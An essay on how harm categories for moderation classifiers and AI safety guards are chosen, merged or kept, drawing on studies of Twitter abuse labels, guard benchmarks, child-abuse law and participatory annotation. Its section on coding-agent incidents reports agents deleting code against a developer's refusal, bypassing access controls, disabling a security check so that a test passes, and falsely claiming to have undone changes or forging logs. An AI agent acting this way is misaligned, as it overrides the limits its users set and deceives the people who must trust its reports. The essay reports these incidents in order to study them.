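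The formula also assumes that scores are accurate probabilities, so about one in 100 messages with a score of 0.01 should really be a threat. For a rare harm, checking this takes thousands of labelled messages, including harmless ones. Cruz Filho and colleagues had no harmless prompts in the data they set aside for tuning, so they left every threshold at 0.5 because a lower one would always have seemed better.

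### Extra weight for rare harms

During training, a program measures the classifier's errors and adjusts it to reduce their total. If threats make up 2% of the abusive examples, errors on them add little to that total. Developers can correct for this by giving each missed threat more weight, but only if the data show which messages are threats.

Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted the examples in each category by the square root of the ratio of other examples to examples in that category, up to a maximum of 12. To see how much this helped, they trained their smallest neural network with and without the weights:

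| Result | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for self-harm, the rarest category | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| Recall on all harmful prompts | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 16.7% | 9.0% |

The experiment used one small model and a single training run, but the drop for self-harm is too large to dismiss as chance. Self-harm had its own label, with about 1,300 training examples. If the team had merged it into violence, they could not have weighted it separately, and the results would not have included a self-harm score.

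The extra false alarms come from the same arithmetic as the threshold formula. If harmful examples have a weight of 12, an ideal classifier's score passes 0.5 when 12p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1/13, or about 0.08. Weighting a category therefore works much like lowering its threshold. With a merged label, the developer can't weight threats or lower their threshold separately from the other harms.

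### Nine categories folded into "Other"

Merging might also change how well a classifier separates harmful messages from harmless ones. It gives each remaining category more examples, but with fewer categories the model may learn less about what harm looks like.

Ghosh and colleagues ran the closest available test when they trained guards on Aegis 2.0. One version learned the full list of categories, including the nine that the team had drawn from annotators' answers. In the other, the team merged those nine into "Other". Both versions used the same examples with the same safe and unsafe labels, and both started from the same language model. The team trained each version three times and reported its average F1 for recognising harmful content:

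| Test set | Core list plus "Other" | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data, prompts | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix, responses | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a more detailed taxonomy makes a guard more accurate. They suggest that the full list helped because WildGuardMix contains many of the narrower risks, such as phishing and malware.

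The results only modestly support that explanation. The gains on WildGuardMix were under two percentage points each, and a loss on OpenAI's data nearly cancelled them out. Almost all of the overall advantage came from XSTest, where scores also varied most between training runs.

When the team added 5,200 examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests, both versions improved and the shorter list overtook the full one, averaging 0.813 to 0.808. The choice of training examples mattered more than the length of the list.

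The experiment measured safe/unsafe detection, not recall on rare harms. Threats and sexual content involving minors had their own categories in both versions, so the experiment did not test the effect of merging them. If the test sets contain few examples of malware, a guard could lose all ability to recognise it without much change in these averages.

*GLiGuard* uses detailed categories differently. Its model predicts harm categories separately from its safe/unsafe verdict, and a predicted harm category can override a verdict of "safe". For chatbot responses, the override raised F1 on the HarmBench test set from 88.9 to 91.0 because it caught some harmful answers that the verdict had missed. It also caused false alarms, which lowered F1 by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three other test sets. Average F1 stayed at 82.7. An operator who considers misses much worse than false alarms might still prefer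 the override.

### Right verdict, wrong category

Mo and colleagues' GuardZoo dataset allows a direct comparison between detecting harm and naming it. The team tested existing guards before and after training them on GuardZoo's 15 categories. The table gives F1 in percent, with a macro average for the categories:

| Guard | Safe/unsafe, before | Category, before | Safe/unsafe, after | Category, after |
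|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.9 | 3.9 | 90.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 80.2 | 26.6 | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 75.6 | 40.8 | 90.9 | 69.7 |

Llama Guard 3 had learned a different list of harms, so its category score of 3.9 doesn't mean that it failed to recognise nearly every harm. Mo and colleagues attribute the low category scores of untrained guards to the difficulty of adapting to a new taxonomy. Training shrank the gap between Llama Guard 3's safe/unsafe score and its category score from 66 points to 22, so mismatched lists can explain up to two thirds of the original gap. The true share may be smaller, because training also gave the guard thousands of new examples, and its safe/unsafe score rose by 20 points. For ShieldGemma, training closed about 40% of the gap.

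After training, all three guards still scored about 21 points lower on categorising harm than on detecting it. The two scores aren't fully comparable, since the category scores use only unsafe conversations, and a conversation can belong to several categories. But the results suggest a guard can be good at blocking harm and much less reliable at sending each case to the right team.

The guards also did worse on data from new sources. Mo and colleagues kept two of GuardZoo's nine source datasets out of training. On these, the trained Llama Guard 3 scored 66.1 for safe/unsafe detection and 28.9 for categories. Part of the drop in the category score may be artificial, because the macro formula always divides by 15 and the two datasets may not cover every category. The micro average avoids this problem, but it also fell, from 70.4 to 46.4.

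Splitting the work between specialised models helped with some harms. On the group that includes self-harm and child abuse, the small specialised guard scored 78.6, compared with 73.1 for a general guard of the same size. The largest version of the full system scored only slightly higher than the best single guard, at 71.0 against 70.5.

A test can merge categories even when the guard keeps them separate. Ghosh and colleagues report that their guard chose the right harm category in 92% of cases on OpenAI's moderation data. To match their categories to OpenAI's, they accepted several answers for each OpenAI category. For example, either "Hate" or "Threat" counted as correct for a hateful threat. A guard that labelled every hateful threat as ordinary hate would therefore score perfectly on that category.

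### Threats in a classifier trained on the 2018 tweets

Röttger and colleagues tested what a classifier learns from the 2018 Twitter data. They merged Abusive, Spam and Normal into one "non-hateful" category, then trained BERT to classify the released tweets as hateful or non-hateful, with extra weight on the 5% labelled Hateful. The classifier had a macro F1 of 70.3% on unseen tweets from the same dataset.

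HateCheck, their test suite, contains 3,728 short messages in 29 groups, and each group tests one ability. The team wrote the messages themselves after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. The table compares three classifiers: the one trained on the 2018 data, another BERT model trained on the 2017 dataset by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, and Perspective, a commercial product from Google Jigsaw. It shows the percentage of messages that each classified correctly:

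| Type of message | Messages | 2018 data | 2017 data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | 140 | 90.7 | 88.6 | 98.6 |
| Direct threat against a group | 133 | 75.9 | 87.2 | 100 |
| Call to get rid of or harm a group | 140 | 83.6 | 91.4 | 100 |
| Implied contempt for a group | 140 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 85.0 |
| Hate using a slur | 144 | 41.0 | 60.4 | 66.0 |

The classifier trained on the 2018 data missed 32 of the 133 direct threats in HateCheck, even though these threats were explicit. In one, the writer said they would shoot the next member of a group they saw. HateCheck has no test for calm threats such as "We know what time you leave the house", which would probably be harder to detect.

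The missing threat label doesn't fully explain these errors. The 2017 dataset had no such label either, yet the same kind of model caught 87.2% of direct threats after training on it. The two datasets also differ in their tweets, annotators and definitions. HateCheck does show that a set of targeted messages can reveal errors on threats that the overall score of 70.3% did not.

The merger had a clearer effect on threats against individuals. HateCheck labels "I will hurt you" as non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. This makes sense for a hate speech test, but a classifier that gives the correct answer won't flag the threat. If a platform used that classifier as its only filter, merging Abusive with Normal would have caused a recognised kind of abuse to be wrongly labelled harmless.

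The single Hateful label also hid differences between targeted groups. Röttger and colleagues tested the same sentences with different group names inserted. The classifier was right about 74.3% of the sentences about gay people, 52.3% of those about women and 37.1% of those about disabled people. A platform that looked only at its overall results would not know that it was giving disabled people much less protection.

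### Casual swearing under a broad "abusive" label

A merged label can also cause a platform to remove more harmless messages. The 2018 team merged Aggressive into Abusive, which already covered casual profanity, so a classifier could give the same label to a fan's swearing and a message meant to frighten someone.

In 2019, Davidson and colleagues examined who might bear the cost. They trained a simple word-based classifier on 91,951 of the released tweets, then applied it to tweets by two groups of American users. One group mostly used language associated with African American English, and the other mostly used language associated with white Americans. The classifier assigned these labels:

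| Label | African American English | White-associated English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

These figures are flagging rates, not false-alarm rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. The groups might have differed in how often they posted abusive messages, but Davidson and colleagues had expected more racist language and hate speech in the white-associated tweets, since African Americans are often the targets.

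They also compared African American English tweets with other tweets, all containing the same sexist swear word, which people often use casually. The classifier labelled more than 99% of the tweets in each group Abusive or Hateful, so it almost certainly flagged many harmless ones. It chose Hateful for 7.4% of the African American English tweets and 2.7% of the others.

The experiment doesn't show that merging labels caused the disparity. Davidson and colleagues found similar problems in all five datasets they tested. In the 2017 data, which has a separate label for offensive language, the classifier applied that label 2.7 times as often to African American English. The classifier trained on Golbeck and colleagues' data, which has a single harassment label, applied it 1.4 times as often. The choice of tweets and the annotators' own biases probably also matter.

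A separate label for offensive language can still limit the consequences. Davidson and colleagues expect that without it, the classifier would have labelled many of the offensive tweets as hate speech. The separate label also lets an operator act only on hate speech, which is impossible when both have the same label.

An operator who lowers the threshold for the merged Abusive label to catch more threats will also flag more casual swearing. Because of this disparity, speakers of African American English are likely to lose more of their harmless posts than other users. If threats had a separate label, the operator could lower the threshold for threats alone.

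## Who should decide which harms get their own category

A separate label for threats lets an operator treat them differently from insults, but someone has to decide whether to create that label. In the 2018 Twitter study, crowd workers largely made that decision through their votes. Experts, legislators or the people a harm affects could have decided differently, and so could anyone working from the record of past incidents.

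### Crowd workers

Crowd workers bring many viewpoints at a low price. Their votes also show which distinctions people can apply in practice. If most workers can't separate Offensive from Abusive, a classifier trained on their labels won't separate them either.

Mishra and colleagues contrast crowd raters, who express their own views, with trained raters, who follow written guidelines. A team can use crowd raters to learn what a population finds harmful, and trained raters to check whether an item breaks rules that someone has already chosen.

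Founta and colleagues gave workers definitions to follow, as a team would with trained raters, but then used the workers' choices to decide which categories should exist.

Crowd workers can confuse two labels because they lack the knowledge to tell them apart. A worker with no training in chemistry may be unable to tell instructions for a pesticide from instructions for a nerve agent. Merging the two labels would raise agreement among workers, but the team would do better to consult a chemist.

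### Experts on weapons

Vidgen and colleagues define the MLCommons category for indiscriminate weapons as answers that enable, encourage or endorse the creation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or high-yield explosives. Facts about such weapons are allowed, and encouragement to use them falls under violent crimes instead. An annotator therefore has to judge whether an answer merely explains how a nerve agent works or would help someone make it, and five lay people can't settle that by voting.

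Expert knowledge is hard to include in a public test. The MLCommons group left specialist terms out of its prompts so that it could publish them, and accepted that this made the prompts less effective. It also withheld the models' answers because some could enable harm. Its tests simulate a malicious user who knows little about weapons and asks basic questions, so a chatbot could pass them and still help a trained chemist.

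Experts also tend to notice the harms they work on. The committee that produced a careful weapons category did not make clear where threats and stalking belong.

### Categories set by law

Child sexual abuse material needs its own category even if it is rare, because a provider that discovers it has legal duties that don't apply to adult pornography. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2022), an online provider that learns of an apparent case must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The provider must also store the reported material securely and limit employees' access to it.

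Congress tightened these rules in 2024. According to Counsel Stack's legal research page *Reporting requirements of providers*, the amendments extended the storage period from 90 days to a year and also required providers to report child sex trafficking and enticement. They raised the maximum fine from $300,000 to $1 million for providers that repeatedly and wilfully fail to report. Enticement can take place entirely in text messages, so the reporting duty matters for text classifiers as well as image classifiers.

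If a classifier gives abuse material and adult pornography the same label, as Cruz Filho and colleagues' does, the operator has to sort the flagged items again to find which ones to report. The law sets out what providers must do once they find abuse material, but it does not require them to search for it.

Crowd workers cannot be asked to vote on the images themselves, because the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly distribute or possess them, or to access them with intent to view. A company that sent them to an online task platform would risk prosecution, and so would workers who knowingly opened them. Congress also found that every viewing violates the victim's privacy again, and by that reasoning each worker who viewed an image to label it would add a violation. This particular ban covers visual depictions, not written conversations like those in GuardZoo.

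The law can also stop developers from measuring whether their safeguards work. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a British Home Office minister, wrote that companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI system could produce abuse material, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore couldn't identify when a safeguard had failed. According to the UK government's factsheet on the resulting law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a minister can now permit relevant organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing.

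American developers face a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law, but that such exemptions do not protect developers from stricter federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted in the article, argues for a narrow federal exemption. Until there is one, developers may have no lawful way to fully test even a well-defined category.

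The law alone is a poor guide to harm categories because legislators often act late. Making abuse images with AI was already illegal in Britain when offenders began tuning models to produce them, but possessing such a model was not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes possession an offence, with up to five years in prison, though that section did not take effect as soon as the Act became law. A developer who took categories only from earlier law would have left these models out.

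Laws also differ between countries. MLCommons lists prostitution under sex-related crimes, although it is legal in Germany and New Zealand. Vidgen and colleagues relied on international norms to avoid writing a separate list for every country, but acknowledged that they had not tested how well this works.

### People affected by a harm

People targeted by a harm may recognise forms of it that others miss, as some groups of raters did with biased images. In participatory annotation, annotators help design the labels as well as apply them.

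Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, used this approach for hostile language about autistic people. The sentences came from Reddit, and some were hard to judge without context. In one case, the surrounding sentences showed that the writer was referring to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. An annotator who doesn't know that claim could miss the hostility even after reading those sentences.

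The annotators tried several labelling schemes. In one, they answered a program's questions about each sentence, and the program calculated a score from their answers. They then met to relabel sentences together, using a fixed scale, the program and a ranking exercise, and simplified the scheme further.

Participation can therefore shorten a list of categories, as the 2018 pilot did. But annotators who discuss a merger can explain whether two labels mean the same thing or need better instructions. Founta and colleagues had to guess this from correlations between votes.

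Rizvi's review of research on robots for autistic people suggests what researchers miss when they don't ask the people they study. Most studies did not involve autistic people in the design, and nearly a fifth did not include their perspectives at any stage. Only 13.9% used robots that don't resemble humans, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer such robots.

Members of an affected group can disagree with each other, and a small design session can't represent all of them. Some victims can't take part. Nobody should ask abused children to review a harm taxonomy, so organisations that work with them have to speak on their behalf.

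### Categories added after incidents

Incidents can reveal harms that nobody put on a list. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add two kinds of harm to its standard safety tests for new models: emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The announcement followed a lawsuit and news reports about users who had become suicidal or delusional during long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about one in 10,000 messages. A pilot with 200 random items, like the one in 2018, would have had about a 2% chance of including such a message.

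In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) built a taxonomy from incidents and earlier research. They studied coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for a developer. They left out deliberate misuse because they were interested in accidents during ordinary work.

They searched 68,816 papers from 22 conferences and journals and kept 185 that described relevant failures. They then collected 16,586 user reports, called issues, from GitHub, a website where developers share code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and people confirmed 547 as real safety failures.

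One researcher drafted a list of failures from the papers and extended it using 118 of the GitHub reports. Two more annotators practised on 100 reports, then labelled two test sets of 30 and 39 reports. Their agreement with the first researcher's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.93 and 1.00 respectively. All three then labelled the remaining reports and could propose a new category when a case fitted no existing one. When two disagreed, the third led a discussion until everyone agreed.

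The final taxonomy has 33 types of risk in seven groups. A report can have several labels, because one failure often leads to another. In one case, a developer told an agent to add code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. With a single label, the record would have omitted either the disobeyed instruction or the false claim.

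The researchers also scored each incident's severity from 1 to 5, based on the damage and the work needed to repair it:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe harm that people can repair with a lot of work | Inventing a change history to hide an error |
| 3, medium | Damage that is easy to overlook | Disabling a security check so that a test passes |
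| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Unnecessary restructuring |
| 1, negligible | No immediate effect on operation | Minor matters of style |

They scored 150 incidents as critical and 176 as high, together 60% of the total. They scored severity separately, so it doesn't depend on how many incidents a category contains.

The two sources revealed very different harms:

| Type of risk | Incidents | Papers |
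|---|---|---|
| Breaking the user's instructions or limits | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operations, such as deleting files | 134 | 0 |
| Bypassing access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Falsely claiming to have done something | 86 | 0 |
| Buying excessive computing resources | 2 | 0 |
| Copyright violation | 1 | 10 |
| Code tied too closely to one environment | 0 | 3 |

Al Hasan and Biswas drew their categories from both research and incidents. If they had used research alone, as Founta and colleagues did, they would have had no category for destroyed files, and with incidents alone they would have missed code tied to one environment.

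They also kept the category for excessive resources, which had only two incidents. In one of them, an agent set up an expensive database for a small dataset, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. The standard that removed Cyberbullying in 2018 would have removed this category too.

The researchers merged infinite loops and memory leaks into one category, "resource exhaustion", because both use up a computer's capacity. They kept "deception" separate from "fabrication" using a written rule. A false claim is deception, and it becomes fabrication if the agent also forges evidence, such as a test log.

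The taxonomy also has weaknesses. People reviewed only the issues that the three models had selected, so a failure the models missed could not reach the list. GitHub reports come from developers who noticed a problem and wrote about it, but agents' failures may also harm people who never use GitHub, such as customers whose data leaks. The high kappa comes from 69 reports, which probably included few or none of the rarest failures.

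Al Hasan and Biswas also attribute the 48 incidents with financial losses mainly to excessive resources. That category has only two incidents, so either its count or the explanation must be wrong.

A further drawback of basing categories on incidents is that someone has to suffer the harm first. This may be acceptable when the harm is a wasted $2,400, but developers need a category for help with biological weapons before the first case occurs.

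### A rule for merging labels

None of these groups can write a good harm taxonomy alone, so the rule below gives each one the decisions it is best placed to make. The rule is a proposal based on the evidence and has not been tested as a whole.

1. Fix the severe and legally defined categories first, with experts and people the harm affects, before anyone counts labels.
2. Merge two labels only if the harms have similar severity and lead to the same response.
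3. Keep the finer label beneath the merged one.
4. Never drop a label because of a low count alone.
5. Let annotators describe cases that fit no category, and send these to experts.
6. Publish the number of examples and the level of agreement for each category.

The first step protects categories for harms that are unlikely to appear in a pilot. The second follows from the threshold formula, since two harms with the same costs need the same threshold. A team can still use annotators' confusion to choose which pairs of labels to examine, and then ask whether the difference between them matters.

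The third step is to keep finer categories beneath broad ones, so that a merger can be reversed. The MLCommons taxonomy already does this. Its category for non-violent crimes has six subcategories. One of them covers trade in illegal items and has further divisions for dangerous substances, weapons, wildlife and fake goods. Annotators with little training can choose the broad category and leave the finer one to specialists.

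A low count can quickly become out of date, which is one reason for the fourth step. The UK government reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that looks for child abuse material online, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 in 2024. A team that removed its category for these videos in 2024 because of the low count would have been unprepared a year later.

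A team may still drop a label if it duplicates another, describes something that isn't harmful, or requires information that annotators can't get. In each case, the team should state the reason and decide where the label's examples go.

The fifth step builds on Aegis 2.0's "Other" category, which led to nine additions to its list. The sixth step lets outsiders see when a category has too few examples to support any conclusion.

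The rule moves the argument to severity, which someone still has to rate, but people can challenge a severity rating in a way that they can't challenge a vote count. A team can publish a scale like the one for coding agents, ask experts and affected groups to score each harm separately, and show where the scores differ. Every interest group might also ask for its own category, but the second step limits this because a new top-level label has to differ from the existing ones in severity or response.

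### The seven Twitter labels under this rule

Founta and colleagues would have started by adding a category for threats of violence before the pilot began, because such threats are severe, often illegal, and may need an urgent response. Its definition would have covered calm threats as well as open ones. The team would then have gone through the seven original labels.

A platform might hide an Offensive tweet or warn its author. The label can merge with other personal insults that get the same response.

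The Abusive label is harder to place because it mixes insults with casual swearing, which a platform should leave alone. The insults can merge with Offensive. The casual swearing goes under Normal, with a finer label of its own so that researchers can check how often a classifier wrongly flags it.

Once threats have their own label, most of the remaining Aggressive tweets resemble harsh personal insults and can go in the merged category. The finer label records which tweets were aggressive, in case a platform later wants to treat them more strictly.

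The hateful category stays separate, as it was in 2018, because the law and platforms often treat hate speech differently from other insults. A hateful threat gets both labels, so annotators don't have to choose between them.

Cyberbullying includes both threats and repeated harassment. The threats go in the new category, but repeated harassment needs a different unit of annotation, such as the batches of tweets that Chatzakou and colleagues used. If the team can't annotate this way, it should keep the definition on the list and mark it as "not measured", so that other researchers know they can't tell from the dataset whether repeated harassment occurred.

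Spam could also be divided, because its definition combines advertising with phishing and malicious links. A phishing link can cost someone their savings, whereas an unwanted advert wastes a few seconds. Founta and colleagues kept spam as a single label, and the agreement scores gave them no reason to examine the different harms within it.

Workers still label harmless tweets Normal, but tweets that would have fit a removed category no longer get the Normal label by default. Workers who are unsure choose Other and explain why.

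The result is a longer list than the final four labels of 2018:

| Label | Finer labels beneath it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Open threat, calm threat | Urgent review by a person |
| Hateful | Targeted group | Removal |
| Abusive | Offensive, abusive, aggressive | Hiding or a warning |
| Repeated harassment | None | Limits on the account |
| Malicious spam | Phishing, malicious links | Blocking the link |
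| Advertising spam | None | Showing it to fewer people |
| Normal | Casual swearing | None |
| Other | Written description | Review by an expert |

Child sexual abuse images would need a separate process that never involves crowd workers. The researchers would have excluded images from the task and followed the reporting rules if they came across any.

### Money, exposure and false alarms

The rule would have cost the 2018 team more than the $2,000 or so that they needed for crowd judgments. Suppose that calm threats are as rare among the 80,000 tweets, and workers as accurate, as in the earlier comparison of voting rules. An expert then reads every tweet with enough flags, at one minute per tweet and $50 an hour:

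| Flags needed out of five | Tweets for the expert | Threats among them, out of 80 | Cost of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 4,000 | 74 | about $3,300 |
| Two | about 130 | 53 | about $110 |

Reading every flagged tweet would cost more than the whole crowd annotation. Reading only tweets with at least two flags would be cheap but would miss 21 more threats. A small team could reasonably choose the cheaper option if it publishes an estimate of what it missed. Batches for harassment, targeted searches for rare harms and meetings with affected groups would add to the cost.

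Annotators would also see more disturbing material, because a team that searches for threats or abuse will find more of it than a random sample contains. Sending difficult cases to experts spares crowd workers the worst material but concentrates it on a few specialists. Teams can limit this exposure by collecting only as many examples as they need to measure recall, and by using automatic matching for material investigators have already identified.

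British police have a database of child abuse images. According to the UK government, it holds millions of files, and border officers can scan a device for them in about 15 seconds without seeing the images. But the scan finds only known files, so someone still has to look at new ones.

More categories can mean more false alarms. Suppose each category wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, and that these errors are independent. About 2% of harmless messages would get at least one flag with four categories, and 9.5% would with 20 (1 − 0.995^20). Real errors overlap more than this, so the true increase would be smaller, but a team that adds categories should still measure the combined rate as well as the rate for each one. It can also block only the most certain cases and send the rest for review.

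A false alarm can do serious damage when an AI system acts on it. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an incident in which a developer was building a filter to stop people from registering offensive usernames. The coding agent mistook the list of offensive words in the code for harmful content. The developer refused it permission to change the file, but it deleted the code anyway.
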